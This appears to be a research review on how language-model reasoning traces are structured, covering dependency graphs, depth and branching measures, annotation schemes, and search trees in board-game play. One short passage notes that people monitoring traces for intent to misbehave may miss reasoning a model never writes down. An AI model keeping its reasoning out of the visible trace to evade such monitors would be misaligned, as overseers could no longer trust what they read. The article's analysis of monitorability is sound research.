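# The hierarchical structure of language models' reasoning traces and the role of attention in it

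## What does it mean for a reasoning trace to have a hierarchy?

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a language model writes before its final answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write long traces. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training, in which developers reward the model for a good final answer and do not directly supervise the trace. The trace therefore takes whatever form helps the model earn the reward. Reasoning models became mainstream in the year after January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

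Reasoning traces can be long. In *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), a mid-sized reasoning model's responses to ten hard mathematics questions averaged 144 sentences. The sentences come one after another, but the reasoning need not be linear. One sentence may draw on a result from sixty sentences back, and two calculations may proceed separately until a third combines their results. Researchers have therefore tried to recover the structure of traces and learn whether they are deep hierarchies or mostly shallow chains. They also want to know how far attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on its own earlier text, produces that structure or only reflects it.

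Most of the evidence comes from 2025 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: DeepSeek-R1, smaller "distilled" models trained to imitate it, and QwQ-32B. The newest models may not write traces with the same structure.

### How attention connects tokens

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. A series of layers then revises these lists. Each layer contains multiple attention heads, each of which determines how much every token draws on the tokens before it. The model that Bogdan and colleagues studied, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, has 48 layers, with 40 heads in the layer they plot.

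For the token at position i, a head computes a score s(i, j) for every position j up to and including i. It then turns the scores into attention weights:

w(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / [exp(s(i, 1)) + exp(s(i, 2)) + … + exp(s(i, i))]

Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights a token assigns sum to 1. The head mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first token supplies most of what the head passes on. The sum runs only up to i, so a token attends to itself and earlier tokens but never to later ones.

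Because a head's attention weights sum to 1, it can put more weight on one token only by putting less on others. The responses in *Thought Anchors* averaged about 4,200 tokens, and a head that spread its attention evenly over that many would give each about 0.0002. A sentence whose tokens receive much more than that is easy to notice, but it may not matter to the computation.

The order of the layers also limits which earlier results a model can use. When it processes a token in layer 10, it can draw on what earlier tokens held when they entered layer 10, but not on what they held in layer 30. As Korbak and colleagues point out, a result from a late layer can return to the early layers only if the model writes a token and then reads it back. Any sufficiently long series of operations that depend on one another must therefore pass through the trace, which serves as a working memory. A model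 can still do a good deal of work inside the network, including shorter series of such operations, without writing it down.

### One line of text, several possible orders

Suppose that someone buys three trays of 12 eggs and two trays of 10, then breaks 5, and a model has to say how many whole eggs remain. Its trace might contain four steps:

(1) 3 × 12 = 36

(2) 2 × 10 = 20

(3) 36 + 20 = 56

(4) 56 − 5 = 51

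Step (3) uses the results of (1) and (2), and step (4) uses the result of (3). A dependency graph records this by treating each step as a node and drawing an arrow from each step to every later step that uses it:

```
(1) 3 × 12 = 36 ──┐
                  ├──> (3) 36 + 20 = 56 ──> (4) 56 − 5 = 51
(2) 2 × 10 = 20 ──┘
```

The arrows are 1→3, 2→3 and 3→4. No arrow joins (1) to (2), although they are next to each other in the text, so the model could have written (2) first without changing the graph. Mathematicians call an order that places every step after the steps it uses a topological ordering, and this graph has two. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a written solution as one topological ordering of its dependency graph. A chain has only one such ordering, while a graph with separate branches has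 several. The order of the text therefore rules out some dependencies, since no step can use a later one, but it doesn't determine which earlier steps a given step uses.

The same freedom appears in real problems. Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2025), in *DAG-Math*, work through a question about the equation 2 log(x − 1) = log k. The equation requires x > 1, because of the first logarithm, and k > 0, because of the second. A solver may note these two conditions in either order. (The "DAG" in the title stands for directed acyclic graph, a graph whose arrows never lead back to where they started. Dependency graphs are of this kind.)

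Such a graph also depends on what counts as a step. Zhang and colleagues give nodes to facts taken from the question. If the egg problem had a node for "three trays of 12", its longest path would grow by one arrow. They note that researchers usually define steps by rule of thumb, because the same derivation can be divided in more than one way. Some studies treat each paragraph as a step and others use sentences or clauses, so a depth of 20 clauses is not comparable with a depth of 20 paragraphs.

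### Path depth, branching, nesting and link span

Path depth is the number of arrows on the longest path through the graph. In the egg problem, the longest paths are 1→3→4 and 2→3→4, so the path depth is 2. Using the longest path matters when a result feeds the answer both directly and through other steps, because the shortest path would skip those steps. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a node's depth by its longest path to the answer in order to capture the largest number of reasoning steps that involve the node.

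Four steps can also form a star or a single chain. In a star, steps (1), (2) and (3) each feed only the answer, as when a model works out three separate costs and adds them up in step (4). The path depth is 1, the least possible for any graph with an arrow in it. In a single chain, each step after the first uses only the one before, as in 3 × 12 = 36, then 36 + 20 = 56, then 56 − 5 = 51, then 51 ÷ 3 = 17. The path depth is 3. In general, a chain of n steps has no branching and a path depth of n − 1, the greatest possible for n steps.

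Readers can easily misunderstand each other when they call a trace "shallow". Suppose that each sentence of a 144-sentence trace, after the first, used only the sentence just before it. One reader might call the trace shallow because no sentence uses anything further back than its neighbour. Another might call it as deep as a trace of that length can be, because its longest path has 143 arrows. They agree about every arrow and differ only in their use of the word. "Shallow" is best kept for a small path depth and "flat" for a lack of branching or of goals within goals, which makes this trace deep and flat.

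Branching is the degree to which separate lines of work split or merge. The egg problem contains a merge at step (3) and no split. A split occurs when one result feeds two or more later steps, and He and colleagues use the word "branching" only for that case. Some evidence suggests that depth and branching affect a model's performance differently. He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on exercises with data structures and tested it on longer ones. Some exercises formed chains, such as a series of insertions into a list. Others asked for a structure called a segment tree, which required the model to build parts separately and combine them. Performance on the segment trees fell sharply with length even when the model had been trained on whole exercises, and fell to nearly zero when it had been trained only on single operations. He and colleagues conclude that combining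 results from distant branches limits the model more than length alone. But building a segment tree and inserting items into a list differ in more than the shape of their graphs, so the comparison does not cleanly isolate the effect of branching.

Nesting is the degree to which goals contain subgoals that contain further subgoals. For example, a proof may split into an odd and an even case, and the even case may split again. A calculation of fifty successive lines has a path depth of 49, but it has no nesting if every line serves the same goal. The arrows of a plain dependency graph show which steps use which results, so they don't record which goals are part of larger goals. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), an annotation scheme for reasoning traces, captures some nesting because one of its 14 kinds of arrow runs from a coarse plan to a finer subplan or sub-case.

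Link span is how many steps apart two linked steps are in the text. In the egg problem, the arrow 1→3 has a link span of 2 and the others have 1. Unlike path depth, link span can change when a model writes the same steps in another order. Zhong and colleagues use a similar phrase, "edge span", for a different quantity, the gap in depth between two linked nodes. The arrow 1→3 has an edge span of 1 because it crosses only one level of the graph.

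### The Strahler number

Path depth has an obvious definition, but branching can be measured in several ways. One candidate is the Strahler number, which comes from the study of rivers. Ganardi and Lohrey (2025), in *On the complexity of computing Strahler numbers*, trace it to a 1945 paper by the hydrologist Robert Horton, whose ideas Arthur Strahler developed in 1952. A stream with no tributaries has order 1. When two streams of equal order meet, the order of the river below them is one higher. When streams of different orders meet, the river below them keeps the higher order.

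In a reasoning tree, the answer corresponds to the river mouth. A step that uses no earlier step gets 1. Any other step gets the highest number among the steps it uses directly, plus one if two or more of them share that number. In the egg problem, steps (1) and (2) get 1, step (3) gets 2 because it uses two steps numbered 1, and step (4) also gets 2, so the tree's Strahler number is 2. A chain of any length has Strahler number 1. A full binary tree with four leaves, in which four starting results combine in two pairs and the pairs then combine, has Strahler number 3. Ganardi and Lohrey start counting at 0, so their values are one lower.

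When each step combines the results of at most two others, the number is the fewest results that a calculator must hold at once if it works in the best order. A chain requires holding only one running result, but in the egg problem the solver must hold 36 while finding 20. Ganardi and Lohrey credit Andrei Ershov with the original finding, which was about computer registers.

This reading fails when one step has many inputs, because a star with a hundred spokes still scores 2. *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (Dutta, Chakrabarty and Das, 2026) treats width as an independent measure of branching. Width is the largest number of nodes at the same distance from the root (here, the answer), so the star has a width of 100. The table compares the measures.

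| Shape | Steps | Path depth | Width | Strahler number | Longest link span | Valid orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Egg problem | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Star | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Full binary tree, four leaves | 7 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4, if one half comes first | 80 |

The egg problem has the same path depth as the full binary tree and the same Strahler number as the star, so neither measure determines the other. Strahler numbers also grow slowly with tree size. A tree needs at least 2ˢ − 1 nodes to reach a Strahler number of s, so a tree of 144 sentences cannot exceed 7. A value of 3 or 4 in a real trace would indicate a good deal of branching.

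The Strahler number is defined for trees, and a dependency graph stops being a tree as soon as two steps use the same result. One can "unfold" the graph into a tree by copying the shared result each time it is used, but Ganardi and Lohrey note that the unfolded tree can be exponentially larger. Take a trace that lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers, where each number after the second is the sum of the previous two. The trace has ten steps, and the model needs only the last two numbers to compute the next. Its unfolded tree has 55 leaves and a Strahler number of 5. Anyone who reports a trace's Strahler number should therefore say how they handled reused results.

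### Four objects called the structure of a trace

These measures apply to any graph, whatever its arrows stand for. Researchers who study reasoning traces draw at least four kinds of graph and call all of them "structure".

The most direct dependencies are those stated in the text. A human or machine annotator reads the trace and marks which earlier steps each step builds on, as Lee and colleagues do. The resulting graph follows the logic of the text, and building it requires no access to the model. Studies differ in which text they annotate. *DAG-Math* covers the tidy solution a model shows its user but not the exploratory trace before it, while the graphs in *LLMs Think with DAGs* come from reference proofs and worked solutions.

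A search tree records the approaches that a trace tries, including those it abandons. If the model wrote 3 × 10 = 30, noticed the mistake and began again, the false start would be a branch of the search tree, even though the answer would not depend on it. An arrow in this tree means "tried next from this point", not "used by". Dutta and colleagues describe a classical way to write a tree as one line without losing its structure. The line records a walk through the tree, with U for each move down to a new node and D for each return. A problem with approach A, two attempts under A, and then approach B becomes UUDUDDUD. Real traces are less explicit. Where this code has two Ds before B, a model may write only "Alternatively", and the reader has to guess whether B replaces the last attempt or the whole approach.

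The pattern of attention comes from inside the model. For each head, Bogdan and colleagues average the weights over all pairs of tokens between two sentences, which gives a grid of sentence-to-sentence weights. To turn this grid into a graph, a researcher must decide which heads to use and how much weight counts as an arrow, because the formula above gives every earlier token some weight, however small. Bogdan and colleagues warn that a high weight alone does not establish a causal link.

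Establishing a causal link between steps requires changing something about one step and measuring what happens to later steps. A researcher can, for example, block all attention to the step or have the model write a different sentence in its place. Bogdan and colleagues use both methods and distinguish the effects they capture. Blocking attention is meant to measure the direct effect of one sentence on another, while replacing the sentence also captures effects that pass through the sentences in between.

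The egg problem shows how these could differ. By the logic of the text, step (3) depends on step (1). But 3 × 12 is easy, and a model might recompute it from the question when it reaches step (3). Blocking step (1) would then change little, so the causal graph would have no arrow from step (1) to step (3). Some attention heads might still give step (1) a large weight. This example is made up, but Lee and colleagues report that in real traces the causal links between steps do not reflect the relations stated in the text.

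People who monitor a model by reading its trace, for example to catch an intention to misbehave, see the dependencies stated in the text but have to infer the causal ones. If the two differ, a monitor may trust a step that did not affect the answer, or miss reasoning the model never wrote down.

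## How does each step in the text depend on earlier steps?

Before language models wrote long traces, researchers already linked each step of a solution to its premises, the earlier statements it follows from. In their review of this work in *ReasoningFlow*, Lee and colleagues credit Bhavana Dalvi and colleagues (2021) with graphs that connect known facts to a target conclusion through intermediate conclusions. In arithmetic, identifying a step's premises is almost mechanical, because they are the earlier steps that first produced the numbers it uses.

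Most sentences have no such markers. Zhan Ling and colleagues (2023) and Sagnik Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) therefore defined premises by what someone needs to check a step. The premises must be complete, meaning that they contain enough information to judge whether the step is right, and minimal, meaning that removing any one of them makes the set incomplete. In the egg problem, the two multiplications form such a set for the step 36 + 20 = 56. The set would no longer be minimal if it included the number of broken eggs, and it would be incomplete without 2 × 10 = 20.

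Reasoning models write many sentences like "Let me check that", which explain why the next calculation is there but have no logical consequences. A premise graph can't represent this role. ReasoningFlow still links each step to a complete and minimal set of earlier steps, but adds labels for plans, checks and changes of approach.

### Where one step ends and the next begins

Annotators have to split a trace into steps before they can link the steps, and research groups split traces in different places. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) splits at blank lines, finds the most common opening words across a large collection of traces, and then splits again at those words. *REASONINGLENS* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2026) splits at words that signal a decision, such as "wait" or "alternatively".

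A step in ReasoningFlow is usually a sentence, but annotators split a sentence when its clauses have different functions. For example, they split "That leaves 51, but I should double-check" into a calculation and a plan.

Lee and colleagues found that language models segmented long traces poorly when given the whole text at once. The pieces often didn't match the original text, and some were more than 10,000 characters long. They now split the trace into paragraphs using rules, have a model segment each paragraph, and match the pieces back to the original. In nearly all the remaining disagreements between the model and human annotators, one divided a sentence that the other left whole. The model made the extra cut in 64.2% of these cases. Judging from examples, Lee and colleagues think the graph keeps its overall shape despite these differences. That seems fair, but an extra cut on the longest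 path still increases path depth.

### Labels for steps and arrows

ReasoningFlow has eight types of step, plus a Context label for text the user supplied. Planning, Reasoning and Reflection are the core types, and Lee and colleagues treat the other five as special cases of Reasoning. The examples in both tables are invented and use the egg problem.

| Step type | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
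| Planning | States what to do next | "First, the large trays." |
| Reasoning | Derives something new from earlier steps | "3 × 12 = 36." |
| Reflection | Gives an opinion on an earlier step | "That seems low." |
| Fact | Recalls knowledge from outside the problem | "A dozen is 12." |
| Restatement | Repeats the question or an earlier step | "As before, we have 36." |
| Assumption | Adopts a premise that may be false | "Suppose all 5 came from one tray." |
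| Example | Illustrates a general idea | "With 2 broken, a tray of 12 has 10 left." |
| Conclusion | Answers the question | "So 51 whole eggs remain." |

The 14 types of arrow fall into four groups. The "reason" arrows show what a step comes from, the "plan" arrows show how plans arise, the "reflect" arrows attach opinions, and the "validate" arrows join steps that agree or conflict.

| Group | Arrow | Earlier step | Later step |
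|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | infer | "3 × 12 = 36." | "36 + 20 = 56." |
| Reason | execute | "Now the small trays:" | "2 × 10 = 20." |
| Reason | restate | "3 × 12 = 36." | "We had 36 in the large trays." |
| Reason | elaborate-fact | "Shops sell eggs by the dozen." | "A dozen is 12." |
| Reason | exemplify | "Broken eggs don't count." | "With 2 broken, a tray of 12 has 10 left." |
| Plan | proceed | "That makes 56 eggs." | "Now I subtract the broken ones." |
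| Plan | verify | "56 − 5 = 51." | "Let me double-check." |
| Plan | decompose | "Let me count all the eggs." | "First, the large trays." |
| Plan | backtrack | "I'll count them one by one." | "Alternatively, I could multiply." |
| Reflect | positive | "36 + 20 = 56." | "That looks right." |
| Reflect | negative | "3 × 12 = 30." | "No, that's wrong." |
| Reflect | uncertain | "56 − 5 = 51." | "I'm not sure about this." |
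| Validate | support | "56 − 5 = 51." | "Another way: 31 + 20 = 51." |
| Validate | attack | "3 × 12 = 30." | "3 × 12 is actually 36." |

Only some of these arrows show that a later step uses an earlier one. An attack arrow runs from the wrong product, 30, to the right one, 36, although 36 does not depend on 30. A backtrack arrow connects a plan to its replacement, as in a search tree. The full graph therefore includes both dependence and search, so anyone measuring its path depth must first decide which arrows to count.

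Some of the annotation rules also affect depth and link span. When a trace covers an even case and then an odd case, the guide allows a proceed arrow from the first assumption to the second. A path through ten such cases therefore gains nine arrows, even though the cases are all on the same level. If the model repeats "we had 36" just before adding, the infer arrow still starts from the original multiplication, which gives a long link and a short path. Each conclusion also receives an arrow from every earlier conclusion about the same question, so an answer stated k times adds k(k − 1)/2 arrows, or 10 for five statements.

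### How far human annotators agree

To test the scheme, Lee and colleagues annotated 31 traces by hand, about 2,100 steps in all. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of QwQ-32B, had written them in answer to mathematics, physics and chemistry questions. Two annotators worked on each trace without consulting each other, and the team then measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

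A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers commonly treat values above 0.8 as highly reliable. The annotators reached 0.885 when labeling the types of 1,657 steps and 0.919 when labeling 122,630 pairs of steps. For each pair, they decided whether an arrow joined the two steps and, if so, which type it was. Correcting for chance matters a lot for the pairs because the vast majority have no arrow, so two people who drew no arrows would agree on every pair.

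These values are high for such a detailed scheme, and they show that people can find the same structure in a messy trace. The test somewhat favoured agreement, though, because all four annotators had co-written the paper and they started from the same division into steps, made by one of them. The scores therefore do not measure disagreement about where steps begin and end.

### What machine annotation costs

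Lee and colleagues then used language models to annotate 1,260 traces containing about 247,700 steps. The traces came from five open-weight models, which each answered the same 252 questions. Thirty questions came from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 198 from GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. The other 24 were debatable statements on which the model had to take a side. DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B are reasoning models, while DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct are not.

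A trace of 455 steps has 103,285 possible pairs, too many to list in one answer. The annotating model therefore takes one step at a time and names the earlier steps that it needs. Lee and colleagues compared five models on the hand-annotated traces. The best at drawing arrows, Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro, reached an F1 score of 0.646. F1 combines precision P, the share of the machine's arrows that people also drew, with recall R, the share of people's arrows that the machine found:

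F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If its precision and recall were equal, Gemini would miss about 35 of every 100 arrows that people drew and add about 35 that they did not draw. Some of these errors are arrows in the right place with the wrong label. On the measure used for the human annotators, Gemini scored 0.677 and the annotators scored 0.919.

Accuracy on the full collection may be even lower, because in the test the machine worked with text that people had already divided into steps. After repeated service failures, Lee and colleagues also had to annotate 289 of the 1,260 traces with a weaker model, Gemini-3-Flash, whose F1 for arrows was 0.583. They report a higher figure of 0.869 from 30 traces in which a person corrected the machine's graph, but acknowledge that a person annotating from scratch would probably have agreed with it less.

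Models are much better at identifying clear-cut dependencies. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three versions of GPT-5.4 500 synthetic logic problems whose proofs list the premises of every step, and asked them to recover these dependencies. The models scored 1.0 on most problems. They may score lower on real traces because the text is messier or because they must choose among 14 labels, but the two studies cannot separate these causes.

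The annotating model's output may also depend on its instructions. In the ReasoningFlow prompt, the model is told that, with a few exceptions, a step's sources are close to it. Bogdan and colleagues tell the model in their *Thought Anchors* prompt not to forget long-range dependencies. Zhang, Li and colleagues let the model choose only from the steps on the current main branch and a few branch ends. They consider this sufficient in practice, but no other step can receive an arrow. In a synthetic proof from Zhong and colleagues, the conclusion that Fiona is nice depends directly on an early result, that Fiona is green. A method limited to nearby steps would miss that arrow.

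These errors affect averages less than paths. When Lee and colleagues count arrows, the missing and extra ones partly cancel out. But a false arrow can join two unrelated lines of reasoning, and if a machine finds each true arrow with probability 0.65, independently of the others, it recovers every arrow of a given ten-arrow path only about 1.3% of the time. When Lee and colleagues annotated DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces again with GPT-5.1, the share of mistaken steps that the graph connected to a wrong final answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. They suggest this is partly because GPT-5.1 finds fewer arrows.

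### Few arrows per step, whatever the length

The graphs differ in size: QwQ-32B averages 455.6 steps on an AIME problem, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct averages 29.2 on a debatable statement. But Lee and colleagues report an average of between 1.3 and 2.0 incoming arrows per step for every combination of model and dataset, so a step in a long trace draws directly on about as many earlier steps as one in a short trace. Since the average includes all 14 types of arrow, the number of logical premises per step is probably smaller.

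Lee and colleagues also compared the kinds of link that different models produce. They broke each graph into triplets of earlier step, arrow and later step, such as Reasoning–verify–Planning, and calculated how common each triplet was. They then measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between models, which is 0 when two distributions P and Q are identical:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Here M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P‖M) is the sum of P(x) log[P(x)/M(x)] over all triplets x. The divergence was 0.083 between Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3, but only 0.010 between their reasoning counterparts, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Separate companies trained these two reasoning models from different starting points, so the similarity suggests that reasoning training makes traces more alike in style. Lee and colleagues did not test distilled models or closed ones such as Claude and Gemini.

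The way steps depend on earlier steps varies more by task than by model. The mathematics traces contain more inferences from one reasoning step to the next, and the science traces more often confirm an earlier answer. In the debate traces, planning steps tend to follow other planning steps, as the model lists one argument after another.

Rhetorical Structure Theory, a scheme that linguists use for human writing, arranges a text as a tree whose links never cross. Lee and colleagues calculate that about 42.6% of ReasoningFlow's arrows would have to be removed before the graphs met that condition, so the traces evidently do not finish one topic before starting the next. A tree can have crossing arrows, though. Suppose the egg solver writes 3 × 12 = 36, then 2 × 10 = 20, then 36 − 5 = 31, then 31 + 20 = 51. The arrows 1→3 and 2→4 cross, yet the graph is a tree, and swapping the two middle steps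 removes the crossing. The ReasoningFlow graphs are not generally trees because they have too many arrows. A tree has one arrow fewer than it has steps, so it averages just under one incoming arrow per step, and these graphs average at least 1.3.

### Why few arrows do not settle depth

The average number of incoming arrows per step is the total number of arrows divided by the number of steps, however the arrows connect. An average of one or two is therefore not evidence for a shallow structure or a simple chain. The table shows five graphs that a trace of 455 steps could have.

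| Shape | Arrows | Incoming arrows per step | Path depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step feeds all the others | 454 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Balanced binary tree | 454 | 1.00 | 8 |
| Single chain | 454 | 1.00 | 454 |
| First two steps feed all the others | 906 | 1.99 | 1 |
| Chain in which each step also uses the one before last | 907 | 1.99 | 454 |

At either end of the range, path depth can fall almost anywhere between its smallest and largest possible values. The triplet comparison does not distinguish these shapes either. If every step is Reasoning and every arrow is infer, all five graphs consist of the same triplet, so the divergence between any two of them is 0.

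How deeply the reasoning is nested is also an open question. Counting decompose arrows would not reveal the number of levels of subplans, because ten arrows could connect one plan to ten subplans or form a chain in which each plan contains the next. The closest thing to a published count of nesting is from Lee and colleagues, who found 2,514 places, about two per trace, where one assumption led to another. They associate this pattern with working through cases one at a time, and the count does not show how often a case contained further cases.

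*REASONINGLENS* produces a hierarchy by having a model group small steps into larger strategic blocks, such as splitting up the problem or checking a result. The method is designed to produce two levels, so finding them in a trace is not evidence that the reasoning itself had two levels. The graphs of blocks are also approximate, averaging 69.7 out of 100 across five models in similarity to reference graphs that GPT-5.4 drew and people checked.

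Measuring link spans would help settle the question of depth, because the spans along any path add up to the distance in the text between its first and last steps. A path from step 1 to step 455 has 454 arrows if every span is 1, about 151 if the spans average 3, and about 9 if they average 50. The average should cover only the links on the path, because the path to the answer may be short even in a trace full of short links if most of those links belong to approaches that the model abandoned.

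We found no published figures for the longest path or the span of links in graphs annotated from the text of real reasoning traces. Lee and colleagues leave anything larger than a triplet to future work, including the full set of premises behind a conclusion and the tree of plans and subplans. The nearest figures we found measure the effects of suppressing attention rather than links in the text. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), blocking one unit had an effect above the study's threshold on the next unit in over 91% of cases, but on units at least 11 places later in only 17% to 26%.

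## How far do models branch and look ahead when they search for an answer?

A search tree includes the approaches a model abandoned, so it can have a very different shape from the dependency graph of the same trace. If a model pursues one approach for 200 sentences, gives up, and then solves the problem another way in 20, the failed approach is the largest branch of the search tree. A long calculation without false starts has a search tree with only one branch, even though its answer depends on a long chain of steps.

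Measuring the depth of a search tree requires a unit. In a board game the natural unit is a move, so a branch that looks four moves ahead has a depth of four. Mathematics problems have no natural unit, so researchers have to choose one.

### Building a tree from a mathematics trace

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, take their unit from an outline of the solution. Their tool, LCoT2Tree, uses the language model DeepSeek-V3 to turn a long trace into a tree in five stages:

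1. DeepSeek-V3 writes a sketch of the solution, which is a numbered list of its key steps. The prompt tells it to leave out backtracking and rechecks and to keep only the correct version of each step.
2. A rule splits the trace into "thoughts" wherever it finds a marker phrase such as "Wait", "Hmm", "Alternatively" or "Let me verify".
3. DeepSeek-V3 matches each thought to one or more steps of the sketch.
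4. DeepSeek-V3 compares each thought with the one before it and labels it as a continuation, an exploration of something new, a backtrack that corrects the previous thought, or a verification.
5. A program adds the thoughts to the tree in order. If a thought starts at a later sketch step than the latest node, the program attaches it below that node. Otherwise, the program goes back to the most recent node one sketch step earlier and starts a new branch there. A thought that covers several sketch steps becomes a chain of several nodes.

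The egg problem shows what these rules do. Suppose the sketch has four steps: the large trays, the small trays, the total, and the subtraction. The trace contains three thoughts:

- A: "3 × 12 = 36, and 2 × 10 = 20."
- B: "Wait, was that 3 × 12? Yes, 36."
- C: "Hmm, so 36 + 20 = 56, and 56 − 5 = 51."

Thought A covers sketch steps 1 and 2. Thought B returns to step 1, so the program starts a new branch from the root. Thought C begins at step 3, which comes after step 1, so the program attaches it below B:

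```
start ──┬── A: step 1 ── A: step 2
        └── B: step 1 ── C: step 3 ── C: step 4
```

A branch in an LCoT2Tree tree means only that the model returned to an earlier part of the solution. Branches don't show which thoughts depend on each other, since thought C uses the 20 from thought A even though the two are on separate branches. They also don't distinguish checks from alternative approaches. Thought B is a check, but a new approach to step 1 would have produced a branch in the same place, because the labels from the fourth stage don't affect where a node goes.

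The depth of the tree depends on the sketch. If DeepSeek-V3 had listed the two multiplications as one step, the same trace would have reached a depth of 3 instead of 4. Abandoned approaches cause a more serious problem, because the sketch describes only the solution that the model settled on, but the prompt for the third stage requires a match for every thought except, if necessary, the first. A dead end that used an unrelated method must therefore be matched to a step in the sketch, and its depth shows which part of the final solution it resembled, not how far the model pursued it.

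In the May 2025 version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues do not report any measure of agreement between human annotators or compare their trees with trees drawn by people. Their main evidence is that the trees help predict whether an answer is correct, but a tree can do that without accurately representing the search.

### Tree shapes on different tasks

Jiang and colleagues describe the trees of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, on four sets of questions. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, the trees slope diagonally downward. The model works through some early steps, goes back, and gets further on a later pass. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the trees have many parallel sibling branches, which the model rarely explores or checks further.

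Trees for GPQA's science questions have nodes with many children because the model keeps returning to the same difficult concept. Trees for MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many subjects, are small and shallow, with little branching.

These descriptions come from inspecting drawings of the trees, and Jiang and colleagues give no average width or depth for each task. They also trained a classifier to predict which dataset a question came from, given its tree. It separated MATH from GPQA with 83.5% accuracy, while a classifier using only trace length reached 50.5%, about the same as guessing. The trees evidently contain information about the task, but the classifier also received a running count of tokens at each node, so it didn't rely on shape alone.

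On MATH, the same method distinguished R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from xAI's Grok-3-mini with 93.2% accuracy, but distinguished it from DeepSeek-R1, the model it imitates, with only 67.9%. Part of this difference may come from the method's second stage, because Jiang and colleagues used a longer list of marker phrases for Grok-3-mini than for the DeepSeek models. But a longer list should produce more thoughts, and Grok-3-mini's trees had fewer nodes and branches. Its traces probably do follow a straighter path, unless they mark changes of direction with words on neither list.

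### Counting moves in four-in-a-row

Board games avoid the problem of the sketch because their rules define what a move is. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play four-in-a-row against each other. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty cell of a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to line up four pieces wins. Chen and colleagues analyzed the 14 models whose full traces they could read, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B. These models wrote 9,696 traces.

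GPT-5 turned each trace into a search tree. The root is the current board, the first level is the moves the model considered, the second is the replies it expected from its opponent, and so on. A ply is one move by one player, so "if I play here, they block there, and then I win here" is three plies deep. GPT-5 included only moves stated explicitly in the trace.

To check these trees, a person drew their own by hand for 140 traces. GPT-5's trees had the same maximum depth in 98.6% of the traces and the same number of first moves in 87.9%. The whole tree matched in 75.0%, and mismatches were typically a single node. These trees are much better validated than LCoT2Tree's, although the task is also easier when every node has coordinates on a board.

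Most of these trees are wide and shallow. The hand-drawn ones contain 1,150 moves, of which 800 are possible first moves, 186 are replies, and 164 are deeper. The maximum depth a model reached on each turn, averaged over its turns, ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies, with a mean of 1.78 across models. The shallowest model almost never wrote down an opponent's reply.

A 2023 study by Bas van Opheusden and colleagues found that human players of the same game look 4 to 6 plies ahead, and further as they gain expertise. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the human and language-model figures measure different things. Van Opheusden and colleagues inferred human depth by fitting a model to players' moves, while the figure for language models counts only what they wrote. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) notes that the human players also had hours of practice. It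 found that people who are new to a game plan quickly and look only a short way ahead. The language models' trees therefore look more like beginners' planning than practiced players' planning.

Models with larger trees won more games. GPT-oss-120B also built larger trees and won more when Chen and colleagues increased its reasoning effort. To separate the effects of breadth and depth, they regressed each model's win rate on its average number of first moves (breadth) and its average maximum depth. The coefficient was 0.075 for breadth (p = 0.0025) and −0.015 for depth (p = 0.82), so depth had no detectable effect after accounting for breadth. But the regression included at most 14 entrants, and those that searched deeper also tended to search more broadly, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from depth.

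### Do deep branches predict the chosen move?

Chen and colleagues next examined how the tree relates to the move the model finally played. They scored every board position s with a function h(s), which adds up features such as two or three pieces in a row with room to become four. The player's features raise the score and the opponent's lower it. They then compared several ways of using these scores to predict a move.

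The full-tree version scores the positions at the ends of the branches and passes the values up to the first moves. It assumes that each player will choose the continuation that is best for that player, a rule called minimax. The myopic version scores only the position immediately after each first move and ignores everything deeper. A third version, the discount model, mixes the two. When the opponent moves next, the value of position s is

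V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ min V(s′)

where s′ stands for the positions after the replies in the tree, and γ lies between 0 and 1. When the model itself moves next, the formula takes the maximum instead of the minimum. Setting γ to 0 gives the myopic version and setting it to 1 gives the full-tree version. All the versions turn the values of the candidate moves into probabilities with the same formula that attention heads use to turn scores into weights.

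Suppose a trace contains two first moves. Move A leads to a position worth 3, but the trace includes a reply that reduces it to −5. Move B leads to a position worth 2, and the only reply included reduces it to 1. The myopic version gives A a probability of 0.73, while the full-tree version gives it 0.002. The discount model prefers B once γ exceeds 1/7, so even a small weight on deeper positions would show up in choices like this one.

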